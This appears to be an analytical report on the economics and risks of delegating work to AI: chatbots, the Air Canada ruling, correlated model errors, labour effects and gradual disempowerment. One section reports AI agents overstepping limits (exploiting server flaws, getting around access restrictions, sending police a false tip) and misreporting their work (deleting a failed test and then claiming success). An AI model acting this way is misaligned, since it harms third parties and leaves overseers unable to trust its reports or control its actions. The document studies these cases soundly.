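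Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the assistant spread the habits of the best agents to everyone else. A firm that replaces its agents also loses the people who work out how to solve new problems. When a product changes, the system has no good conversations to learn from until somebody has handled the first complaints.

Giving agents an AI assistant also saves less than using a chatbot with an easy handover. Resolving 14% more problems an hour cuts staff costs per problem by about 12%, which would reduce the association's $8.89 to about $7.80, before the price of the software. The chatbot costs $5.29. Newer assistants may save more, but the difference helps explain why managers are tempted to remove the human agent altogether.

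The evidence for replacing human agents with AI is weaker. Much of it comes from companies' own reports and surveys of managers, who know how many agents they cut but often don't know how many customers gave up. The experiment at the online retailer is more rigorous, but it measured sales and didn't test whether AI handles complaints as well as people do.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said passengers could claim the reduction after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought tickets between Vancouver and Toronto for about C$1,640 and later applied for the reduction. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's answer had included a link to a page with the correct policy.

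An Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading, and the airline offered a C$200 coupon. Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot.

In February 2024 the tribunal member Christopher Rivers rejected this defence, calling it "a remarkable submission" that amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, so the airline was responsible for what it told customers. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had no reason to think that one part of the website was less reliable than another. The airline had to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, a total of C$812.02.

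The decision does not bind other courts, but it applied ordinary rules on careless statements, so other firms would be unwise to count on Air Canada's defence. The ruling makes wrong answers more expensive for the firm, though not by much if few customers claim. Suppose a chatbot misleads 1,000 customers a year and each loses C$650. If one in 100 brings a claim and wins C$812, the firm pays about C$8,100, or about C$8 per wrong answer, while its customers lose C$650,000.

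After one successful claim, the firm should look for everyone else affected, as it should after a successful appeal. A chatbot's written records make these customers easier to find than customers misled over the telephone.

### Immediate answers and poor service

Many people complain that companies use chatbots to shift the work of customer service onto customers, who have to keep rephrasing a question or search for a hidden telephone number. Telephone menus already did this, but a fluent chatbot can keep customers talking for longer before they realize it can't help.

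Without an AI system, customers often have to wait in a queue or until an office opens. A customer who wants to know at midnight whether a payment went through gains a lot from a correct answer in two minutes, and Klarna's assistant gives such answers in more than 35 languages. A customer who disputes a debt has much more to lose from a wrong answer, and may need somebody who can make an exception. Bain & Company expects AI-supported chatbots to cut costs and improve satisfaction at firms that lack good online self-service, but warns that firms can lose customers by forcing them to use chatbots.

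*Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI Agent* (Tangermann, 2026) reports on a 2026 survey of 1,001 American adults, in which 25.9% said their biggest frustration was a bot that didn't understand them and 22.8% said it was long waits on hold. About 85% said they would be likely to embrace an automated system that solved their problem nine times in ten. Parloa, which sells such systems, paid for the survey. Still, the answers suggest that most people object more to bad service than to automation.

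Competition can make firms care about this, but only if customers can leave. In the earlier example, making employees hard to reach saved $12 for each abandoned problem. A shop that expects $100 in future profit from each customer loses money by doing this if more than about 12% of the customers who give up go elsewhere. The housing association's tenants can't easily move home just to get away from a bad chatbot, so the association would keep the whole saving. The same is true of a tax office or the only water company in town.

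Even in a competitive market, customers usually find out how good a firm's service is only after something goes wrong. They can compare prices before they buy, but they can rarely compare their chances of reaching a person, so a firm that spends more on service may gain few new customers. If every rival uses a similar chatbot, switching firms doesn't help either. Firms may instead compete by selling better service separately. Semafor's *CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski’s blunt truths about Klarna’s AI-first future* reports that Siemiatkowski expects some customers to pay extra for a real person. That would suit people with money, but customers disputing a debt are often the least able to pay for it.

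### Rights to reach a person

Some lawmakers want to guarantee customers access to a person. In the European Union, a 2023 directive on financial services sold at a distance, such as online loans, gives consumers the right to ask for a person if the seller uses a chatbot or similar tool. Consumers can use this right before they enter the contract and, in justified cases, afterward. Member states had to apply the rules from 19 June 2026.

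The Keep Call Centers in America Act, which two US senators introduced in July 2025, would require firms to tell customers when they are dealing with AI and to transfer them to a person in the United States on request. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

Spain has gone further than the directive with a law of December 2025 that gives customers of large companies and of essential services, such as electricity, the right to speak to a person. Companies have until late December 2026 to adapt. The law also sets a target of answering most calls within three minutes. Without such a limit, a company could offer customers a person but make them wait a very long time to reach one.

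## Errors shared across cases and organisations

A customer who gets a wrong answer from one company's chatbot can try a competitor, but the competitor may use the same model and give the same wrong answer. Errors are easier to tolerate when they are independent, and they stop being independent when everybody uses one system. An error rate that does little harm in one worker can therefore do a lot of harm in a system that everybody uses.

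### Failing the same people every time

Suppose 10,000 people with valid identity papers each apply to open an account at ten banks. The banks have 1,000 reviewers between them. Each reviewer handles 100 applications and fails to recognise valid papers 2% of the time, independently of the others. Now suppose instead that all the banks use one system, which fails to recognise the papers of the same 2% of people every time.

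| | 1,000 independent reviewers | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| People refused at least once | 1,829 | 200 |
| People refused three times or more | 9 | 200 |
| People refused by all ten banks | 0 | 200 |

The expected number of errors is the same. But almost everyone a reviewer wrongly refuses can open an account at another bank, while the 200 people the system refuses can't open one anywhere.

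A person usually needs only one bank account, one job or one flat, so a tenth refusal does far more harm than the first. If each refusal only wasted ten minutes, the shared system would do no more harm in total than separate systems, and it would spare about 1,600 people any trouble. No single bank would notice the repeated refusals, because each would see only the 2% error rate it had agreed to accept.

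### How a better algorithm can leave firms worse off

A shared system can also harm the organisations that use it, even if it is more accurate than their staff. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for a simple job market in which two firms each hire one person from the same applicants. Each firm ranks the applicants using either its own recruiter or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in a random order, each taking its highest-ranked applicant who is still available. The model assumes that the recruiters are equally accurate, that their errors are independent, and that applicants accept any offer.

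For example, suppose there are three applicants, who would bring a firm $10,000, $5,000 and nothing above their wages. A recruiter puts the best applicant first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. (In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's models of ranking errors, each extra pair of applicants in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. The factor here is 0.5 for recruiters and 0.46 for the algorithm.) A firm's average gain is then:

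| | Other firm uses a recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a recruiter | $6,208 | $6,144 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | $6,383 | $6,179 |

Each firm earns more by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore choose it and earn $6,179, less than the $6,208 they would earn if both kept their recruiters.

The loss comes from the second hire. The algorithm raises the average value of the first hire from $7,143 to $7,358. But the firm that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice instead of getting a fresh opinion on the remaining applicants. The average value of its hire falls from $5,272 to $5,000, which is more than the first firm gains.

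Kleinberg and Raghavan show that however accurate recruiters are, some more accurate algorithm has this effect if two conditions hold. First, when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about the best applicant, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second choice. Second, a firm that hires second must do better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. Both conditions always hold in the model behind the example, but not in every model of ranking errors. In one common model, sharing an algorithm does no such harm, and in some cases with 15 applicants a firm does better by sharing its competitor's ranking.

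The effect also seems to be small. In the example, it occurs only if the algorithm puts the best applicant first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. The firms would not both use a less accurate algorithm, and both would benefit from a more accurate one. Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples include losses of about 4% and about 0.2%, although they can construct cases with much larger losses. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the loss in a related hiring model, and concludes that sharing an algorithm there "seems to not pose a grave risk to the overall welfare". Repeated rejection of the same people is probably the more serious problem, but these models measure only the quality of the people hired.

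### How often different language models make the same mistake

Organisations that buy from different suppliers may still share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. In a larger set of 349 models, pairs that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choice.

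Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. But accurate models also tended to share errors when their companies and designs differed, so better models may make fewer mistakes but share more of them.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 résumés against job descriptions, then simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. If all the employers used one model, 75% would get none, because every employer would interview the same people. Some of the excluded applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the 20% is not an error rate.

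Applying to more jobs also helps less when employers share a model. In a version of the simulation where each employer had one vacancy and chose at random, applicants who sent 30 applications were about seven times as likely to find a job as those who sent one. When all the employers used the same model, applicants who sent 30 were only about twice as likely to find a job.

Newer studies have found similar patterns in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three companies, on 568 forecasting questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Some of the agreement may be because the outcomes were in the models' training data.

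Several copies of one model add very little. If N forecasters make errors with an average correlation of r, they are worth about this many independent forecasters:

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and even a thousand would be worth less than 1.5.

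*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that part of this agreement arises because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two unrelated models each answer every easy question correctly and 60% of the hard ones, and half the questions are hard. Each model is wrong 20% of the time, so multiplying their error rates suggests that both will be wrong on 4% of questions. They are both wrong on 8%, because all their errors fall on the hard questions. This distinction matters to researchers who want to know why models agree, but an organisation relying on the second model to catch the first one's mistakes would still miss twice as many as the multiplication suggests.

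### Using one AI to check another

Because people's time is expensive, many organisations are tempted to have a second AI system check the first one's work. Suppose two AI checkers each catch 95% of faulty outputs, so each misses a share m of 5%. If r is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is:

m² + r × m(1 − m)

| Correlation between misses | Faults that both miss, per 10,000 | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
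|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 25 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 263 | 48% |
| 0.8 | 405 | 19% |
| 1 (identical) | 500 | 0% |

If the two checkers' misses have a correlation of 0.8, 16 times as many faults get past both as when the misses are independent. The second checker may still be worth using. If it costs a cent per output and catches 95 faults that would each cost $50, it saves more than it costs as long as there are fewer than 475,000 outputs to check. But an organisation that assumed the misses were independent and expected 25 faults to get through would end up with about 400.

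Correlated errors also distort tests that use an AI model as the judge. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. The judge would answer those 800 and 100 others correctly, and would give the same wrong answer as the model on 60 of the remaining 100. The judge would then score the model at 86%, although its true accuracy is 80%.

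An organisation can test whether two checkers miss the same errors by giving both the same few hundred outputs with planted errors and counting the errors that both miss. If they miss many of the same errors, a different kind of check will help more than a third model. For example, a short program can compare the amount in a letter with the amount in the customer's account, and the letter's confident wording won't affect the result.

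### Testing a system until it fails

An error rate is measured on requests from people who were not trying to cause errors, but a dishonest customer who wants a refund can keep trying until something works. A clerk would become suspicious, and the next clerk might respond differently. An AI system is available at any hour and may treat later attempts just like the first.

Suppose each new way of asking for an undeserved refund has a 0.1% chance of working. A customer has a 2% chance of success if a clerk stops them after 20 attempts, but a 95% chance if they can make 3,000. Once the customer finds a request that works, it may keep working, and other people can copy it. An error that used to cost the shop $40 a month can then cost it $40 on each of thousands of requests in a weekend, even though the system hasn't changed.

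A shop may not see the failed attempts, because anyone can rent the same model and practise on it. If many shops use that model, a weakness someone finds at one may also exist at the others.

In 2021 Chinese state media reported that Shanghai prosecutors had charged two people with deceiving a facial-recognition check that the tax authorities used to verify identities. Starting in 2018, the two had used a shell company to issue fake tax invoices worth 500 million yuan (about $76 million). No one could have predicted a loss like this from the check's error rate for honest taxpayers.

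An organisation can limit such losses without knowing the weakness in advance. For example, the shop could use ordinary software to stop all automatic refunds once they reach $2,000 in a day, until an employee has looked at them. The cap would annoy some honest customers on a busy day, but it would limit the loss whatever weakness the fraudster had found.

### When a system pursues the wrong goal

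An AI agent can do harm through a slip, such as misreading a date. It can also read everything correctly and still do harm by continuing when it should stop, because its training rewarded it for completing tasks.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes cases in which Claude did this on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In some cases, it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around a restriction on data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact". According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't complete a task as given.

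Such errors are concentrated in tasks where something blocks the agent. Suppose an agent works around half of the restrictions it meets. If 1% of the tasks in a test involve a restriction, the agent will misbehave in 0.5% of all the test tasks. If the organisation then gives it work where 40% of tasks involve a restriction, the rate will be 20%. Greater ability may not reduce these errors. A more capable agent misreads fewer dates, but it can also find more ways around a restriction.

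An agent may also misreport what it has done, which makes its errors harder for a reviewer to find. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) covers 8,600 real sessions with AI agents that write software. In about 2% of them, the agent seriously misrepresented its success. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had finished converting the tests. A reviewer who read only the agent's summary would have approved the work.

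The case that drew the most attention began with a vague instruction. On 18 July 2026, during an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, included a form for sending tips to the police. Claude filled it in, writing that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions barred Claude from logging in, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

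Unlike in most of the other cases, Claude did not have to get around a restriction to send the tip. It carried out the task as written, although almost any person would have realised that a practice entry could mislead a murder investigation. A longer list of prohibitions would have prevented this tip, but nobody can list every form that an agent should not fill in.

Claude's tip did little damage. The police found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. But they learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after Claude sent it, and they called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Delays matter more for a widely used system. An agent that does 50,000 tasks a day and takes a harmful action in one of every 10,000 will take about 400 harmful actions in 81 days.

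### Whether people are any better

People also share errors. Reviewers who attend the same training can learn the same mistake, and those with the same prejudice will refuse the same applicants. People are inconsistent too, and fraudsters can charm or bribe them. The bank example, with its 1,000 independent reviewers, therefore makes human judgement look better than it is.

Suppose that half of the reviewers' errors come from a shared prejudice. All ten banks would then refuse the same 100 or so people, compared with 200 under the system. If the reviewers also made twice as many errors, they would exclude 200 people from all ten banks, just as the system does, and wrongly refuse others at random as well. The system would then be the better choice. An organisation, or a regulator with data from several organisations, should therefore compare people and the system on how often each fails the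 same individuals, as well as on average error rates.

Sharing a system may also make manipulation easier to repeat, though the argument for this is weaker. A trick that works on a shared system can work everywhere the system is used on the same day, whereas a fraudster who deceives one clerk has to start again with the next and may be recognised.

### Whether a fault can be corrected everywhere at once

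An advantage of shared systems is that they can be changed much faster and more completely than the habits of a large workforce. A supplier can change a shared system in a day, while retraining 1,000 reviewers could take months, and some would forget the lesson. For example, by the time it published the October report, Anthropic had turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

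But someone has to find the fault first. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 records of Claude's work. The search missed a set of records containing the fourth, from January, which the company did not discover until August.

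Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four cases and no others as serious. The scale is reassuring, but Claude was checking the work of Claude models, so it may have overlooked the kinds of misbehaviour it is prone to. Finding all four known cases is also consistent with missing up to about half of such cases.

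If a system uses last year's refund policy, replacing the document solves the problem, but a tendency to work around restrictions is harder to correct because there is no single line to edit. Anthropic says it is changing Claude's training to "reduce the likelihood" of further misbehaviour, which is a more modest aim than removing it. An update can also spread a new fault as quickly as it corrects an old one, and it does nothing for people the system has already failed unless somebody reopens their cases.

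### How much varied suppliers help

Using different suppliers reduces shared errors. In the simulation by Kim and colleagues, it cut the share of applicants who got no interview from 75% to about 20%, still far above the 0.3% that independent choices would produce. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting suppliers or model families can overstate how varied a group of models is. It recommends measuring whether the models fail on the same cases.

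Using more varied models can also reduce accuracy. Employers in the simulation hired the best people when they used the latest model from each company, even though those models shared more errors than randomly chosen ones. An employer has little reason to buy a worse model to help applicants whom its competitors also reject. The loss of accuracy may be smaller for some tasks, because *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that there are often many equally accurate models that disagree about individual people. A supplier could give different customers different ones.

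Variety is especially useful for second opinions. Suppose a second system with the same 2% error rate reviewed the 200 people whom the first had wrongly refused. If the correlation between the two systems' errors was 0.5, the second would accept about 98 of them. A human reviewer whose errors were independent of the system's would accept about 196, but would need to see the original papers, not just the system's reasons for refusal.

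## Effects of widespread delegation on work and human control

When an organisation hands a task to an AI system, it saves the wages it paid for that work, and its workers lose that income. When many organisations do this, the effect on work depends on how much cheaper or better the service becomes. The effect on human control depends on what the workers did besides producing answers.

### So-so automation

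*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) describes two opposing effects of automation on the demand for labour. The displacement effect reduces demand because machines take over work that people did. The productivity effect raises it elsewhere because cheaper production leaves people with more to spend.

Suppose firms pay people $20 each for 100,000 tasks a year, then give all the tasks to software.

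| | Software costs $19 a task | Software costs $1 a task |
|---|---|---|
| Wages lost | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Money saved | $100,000 | $1,900,000 |
| New wages, if 60% of the saving ends up as pay | $60,000 | $1,140,000 |

If software replaces work that cost $20, the same people lose the same work whether the software costs $1 or $19, but the $1 software frees 19 times as much income. The $19 paid to the owner of the more expensive software adds no new spending, because the workers used to spend that money.

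Workers lose overall even in the second column, but only because the table holds the number of tasks fixed. A service that costs a twentieth as much will attract more customers. In the simplest version of Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, people keep spending the same share of their income on the task, so they buy far more of it. If c is the software's cost per task and s is labour's share of national income, automating a few such tasks raises total wages when:

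ln(20/c) > 1/s

When labor's share of income, s, is 60%, roughly the American figure, total wages rise only if the software costs less than about $3.80. Software that costs between $3.80 and $20 is worth buying for the firm but lowers total wages. Acemoglu and Restrepo consider this "so-so automation" a bigger threat to workers than brilliant machines.

Language models usually cost much less than the human work they replace, so when they are only so-so, the more likely reason is that their mistakes use up the saving. For example, the housing association's chatbot with an easy handover to a person took half of the employees' calls, but the problems it left unsolved could cost tenants as much as it saved.

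New kinds of work can make up for displacement. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation reduced American labour demand by 0.48% a year from 1947 to 1987, while new tasks raised it by 0.47%. From 1987 to 2017, the loss grew to 0.70% a year and the gain shrank to 0.35%. These estimates are indirect. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute to automation any fall in an industry's labour share that changes in wages and capital costs don't explain, which could include falls caused by firms' growing power to set prices.

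One reply is that so-so systems improve. On GDPval, a higher success rate more than halved the estimated cost of a task. But workers lose their jobs when a system is barely good enough to buy, and the larger benefits may come years later.

The other reply is that cheap services reach people who had none. A translation program on a night ward without an interpreter helps patients and displaces nobody. This changes if the hospital then uses the program to replace its daytime interpreters.

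### What the employment and productivity data show

The clearest sign of displacement so far is among young workers. Catalini and colleagues cite 2025 research by Erik Brynjolfsson and others that found a 16% relative decline in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment was stable or growing in those where AI mostly assists people.

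The wider economy has looked normal. In an essay, the journalist Derek Thompson observes that economic growth has been average, unemployment is below 5%, and employment and wages have risen even in some jobs that seemed vulnerable. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan discuss his essay in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

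Both findings can be true. If workers aged 22 to 25 make up 8% of an occupation, a 16% fall in their number reduces its total employment by only 1.3%. Growth of 1.4% among everyone else would offset that loss. The fall may also have causes besides AI, such as firms hiring fewer beginners after a boom.

Productivity figures are harder to interpret. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast by Acemoglu that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, which is too little to notice in any one year's statistics. The forecast depends on which tasks AI can do, and that list has grown a great deal since. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that the weak overall effects in current figures could mean either that AI is spreading slowly or that firms are still reorganising and the gains will come later.

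So-so automation should cause job losses with little productivity growth, while slow adoption should cause little of either. The evidence fits slow adoption in most of the economy, perhaps with so-so automation in a few occupations that used to hire many beginners. There is not yet evidence that automation has lowered total employment, or that cheap AI services have created enough new work to replace the work people lose.

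### When releasing unchecked work pays

Catalini and colleagues predict that firms will release more unchecked work as AI gets cheaper. In their model, the cost of checking a task is:

w × t / S

Here w is the checker's pay, t is the time before a mistake becomes apparent, and S is the checker's experience. A programmer learns of some mistakes within a second. Mistakes in pension advice may take 20 years to show, so somebody has to understand the advice well enough to spot them early.

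| | Checking is affordable | Checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| Software is cheaper than a person | Safe industrial zone, such as matching invoices to payments | Runaway risk zone, such as advice on pensions |
| A person is cheaper | Human artisan zone, such as repairing a boiler | Pure tacit zone, such as choosing start-ups to invest in |

The zone names come from the model, but the examples are only illustrations. In the runaway risk zone, releasing unchecked work can be worthwhile. As software gets cheaper, more tasks move into the top row, but they don't get easier to check.

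If staff check a fixed number of AI outputs, the number of unchecked errors can grow much faster than the amount of work. Suppose a firm's AI produces 1,000 outputs a day, staff check 700, and 10% of the rest are faulty. The firm releases 30 faulty outputs a day. If the AI's output grows tenfold and staff still check 700, the firm releases 930, or 31 times as many.

The model also predicts a shortage of checkers, because people learn to check work partly by doing such work themselves. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". In the simplified version of their model, experience grows with the share of time people spend on routine work or simulated practice, and a fixed fraction of that experience is lost each year.

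Suppose workers lose a tenth of their experience each year. Those who spend half their time on routine work settle at an experience level of 5 (0.5 ÷ 0.1). If automation cuts that share to a tenth of their time, their experience declines towards 1. After ten years it is about 2.5, so at the same pay, checking costs twice as much. To stay at 5, workers would have to spend 40% of their time on simulated practice.

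Experienced staff may speed up their own replacement when they correct an AI's mistakes, because each correction can become training data that helps reduce the system's reliance on them. An expert who refuses to help gains little, because the developer can hire another.

### How much of that model is evidence

Catalini and colleagues base their central prediction on the assumption that people do less routine work as AI improves. They do not work out how wages or checking budgets would respond. If checkers became scarce, their pay would rise, and more people might train for the job. The prediction also rests on the assumption, which they do not test, that AI checkers share the blind spots of the AI they check, although the studies of correlated errors give this some support.

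The claim that checking stays expensive is partly a matter of definition. When software takes over a check, such as an automatic test of computer code, that check no longer counts as human verification in the model, which leaves only the checks that people still have to do. A firm's total checking costs could therefore fall sharply even if the remaining human checks cost as much as ever.

The best evidence for the model is that the price of AI is falling quickly and that reviewers' time already makes up most of the cost of many delegated tasks. The decline in jobs for young workers fits the missing junior loop, but it doesn't show that those workers will be worse at checking work in ten years. Catalini and colleagues also cite Matthew Beane's research on robotic surgery, in which trainees had to find unofficial ways to practise because the robot left them less to do.

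AI may instead speed up learning if beginners keep their jobs and use it as an aid. For example, the customer service assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied helped new agents catch up with experienced ones sooner. The model allows for this because simulated practice can replace lost routine work, but a firm has little reason to pay for practice if its rivals can hire the people it trains.

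### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI system tries to seize power. In their view, economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well today partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. These institutions also need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so they can't neglect people for long.

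If AI takes over much of the work people do now, institutions will need people less and may drift towards aims other than serving them. Competition puts any one firm or country that holds back at a disadvantage. The problem can also spread from the economy to politics, as when a company spends its profits from automation on lobbying against limits on it.

Consider a benefits ministry with 1,000 caseworkers, 30% of whom would refuse to carry out an unlawful order. If people handle every case, their refusal stops 30% of the cases. If the ministry keeps only 100 caseworkers and gives 90% of the cases to software that carries out the order, the same rate of refusal stops only 3%. This may happen even if the software is accurate, cheap and popular, and no official intended to remove a check on the ministry's power. If the tax office, the police and the courts make similar choices, people lose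 many such checks at once.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with states that are funded largely by oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and can become less responsive to them. But the comparison doesn't show that this is inevitable. Norway became a major oil exporter and remained a democracy, although it was already one before it found oil.

Redistribution may not solve the problem either. A government could prevent poverty by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, but people would then depend on a government that had less need for their work.

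Only some steps in the argument need AI that is much better than people.

| Step | Is near-human competence enough? |
|---|---|
| Organisations replace people to save money | Yes, where they can bear the errors or pass them on |
| Fewer officials can question or refuse an order | Yes, since the software only has to process the cases |
| Firms and students invest less in human skills | Yes, since people may act on what they expect AI to do |
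| Workers lose the power to strike | Often, if the system can keep a basic service running |
| Human labour becomes a negligible share of the economy | No, AI would have to do nearly all work more cheaply, including new kinds |
| People can't regain control | Probably not, since institutions would have to run, and enforce their decisions, without people |

The early steps are therefore possible with systems organisations already use, but the catastrophe depends on much more capable ones. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this and similar accounts for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. That objection weakens the forecast of permanent disempowerment more than it weakens the concern about the ministry.

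The argument is also mostly theoretical. Kulveit and colleagues draw historical comparisons and describe plausible incentives, but they don't measure how much influence people have already lost. They suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. An organisation could start by counting how many of its decisions an employee still has the authority and time to reject.

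### The case for AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, leaving time to find and correct mistakes (*AI as Normal Technology*, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025).

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from the changes organisations make to use them, all of which take time. Electric power did little for factory productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because owners had to redesign their factories around it. Safety concerns slow adoption further in high-stakes work. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One reason was that it relied on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics,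 which often meant the doctor already suspected sepsis.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to stay in control, because a badly controlled system makes too many mistakes to be profitable. They expect more jobs to consist of specifying, monitoring and auditing AI's work. They favour measures between full autonomy and human approval of every decision, such as limits on what a system can access and automatic stops when something goes wrong. If people had to approve every decision, they think, either the approval would become a formality or the system would lose out to a cheaper and less safe competitor.

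Their best example of accountability is the self-driving car. The company Cruise expanded more aggressively than its rival Waymo, had a worse safety record and lost its licence. Crashes are visible, and people can usually tell whose car was involved.

Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge weaknesses in their case. Social media companies faced much less pressure to make their products safe, because nobody could easily prove that a recommendation algorithm had caused a particular harm. Regulators may also act too late if adoption is very fast. Narayanan and Kapoor take inequality, job losses and the concentration of power seriously, but doubt that these would end in an existential catastrophe. They therefore disagree with Kulveit and colleagues more about how far the damage would go than about whether it could happen.

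### Where the disagreement lies

The two sides disagree most about how quickly organisations will delegate, whether they can later reverse that decision, and whether the people who choose a system will bear the losses it causes.

The adoption figures support Narayanan and Kapoor on speed, since most American businesses still don't report using AI, and most of those that do report it use AI only to help people with tasks. But the Remote Labor Index results show that AI's abilities have improved much faster than the electricity comparison would suggest, and an office can try a language model without rebuilding anything. Organisations do take time to let AI do what it can, but past technologies may be a poor guide to how long this delay will last.

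The evidence is mixed on whether delegation can be reversed. Commonwealth Bank cancelled its 45 redundancies within weeks, and Utah took several medicines off its automated renewal list. In both cases people still had the skills and authority to do the work. By contrast, the Robodebt scheme continued for two years after a tribunal member rejected its reasoning. Firms that stop training beginners may also be unable to make up the gap quickly, because a firm that hires none in 2026 will have none to promote to senior posts in 2036. Nobody has yet tested whether a whole industry could return delegated work to people.

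The case for normal technology is weakest on the question of who bears the losses. Organisational control works when mistakes are expensive for the organisation. But a WISeR contractor can earn money from a wrong refusal, and a firm whose chatbot misleads customers pays little if few of them claim. Insurers' new exclusions will make some firms pay for their own AI errors, which should make them more careful, but the exclusions have no effect on errors that victims never discover. An organisation may therefore have full control of a system that harms other people and no financial reason to change it.

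### Remedies for different failures

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | The organisation gains while others bear the loss | Victims may not know about the error or be able to prove it |
| Audit duties | Nobody outside knows how often the system is wrong | The auditor may depend on the firm it audits, or use AI with the same blind spots |
| Incident reporting | Other organisations repeat a known fault | Somebody has to notice the fault first |
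| Retained human capacity | Too few people can check the system or take over | Every organisation prefers to let others pay for the training |
| Limits on delegating particular decisions | People lose the power to refuse or make exceptions | Organisations have a reason to get around them |

Audits can catch the small, widespread errors that rarely lead to liability claims. An auditor who samples a firm's unchecked outputs can also help set a cap on how many the firm may release. If 10% are faulty and a regulator tolerates at most 30 faulty outputs a day, the firm may release 300 unchecked outputs a day. To release more, it would have to check more outputs or make fewer mistakes. Catalini and colleagues propose a cap of this kind.

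Incident reporting takes few resources and doesn't require agreement about how dangerous AI will become. Kapoor and Narayanan point out in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that people on both sides of that debate support transparency and audits, yet the US federal government had taken no concrete action on either. A reporting rule needs a deadline, because other users can't guard against a fault until they hear about it.

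Retaining human capacity probably requires firms to share the cost of training. Suppose a firm spends $60,000 training someone to check AI work, then gains $20,000 a year from having that person. It recovers its money only if the person stays for three years. A rival that trains nobody can offer the checker $10,000 more a year and still come out ahead. A levy on all firms in the industry, paid back to those that train beginners, would reduce the rival's advantage.

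Limits on delegation address the ministry's problem most directly, since a law can require a person with real authority to decide whether to cut off a family's benefits. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more money a limit costs, the harder firms and countries will try to avoid it. Narayanan and Kapoor object to rules that treat tasks as either fully automated or not automated at all, because they discourage better forms of oversight. Both concerns are reasons to apply limits to a short list of decisions where human discretion matters most, and to provide enough staff to exercise it.

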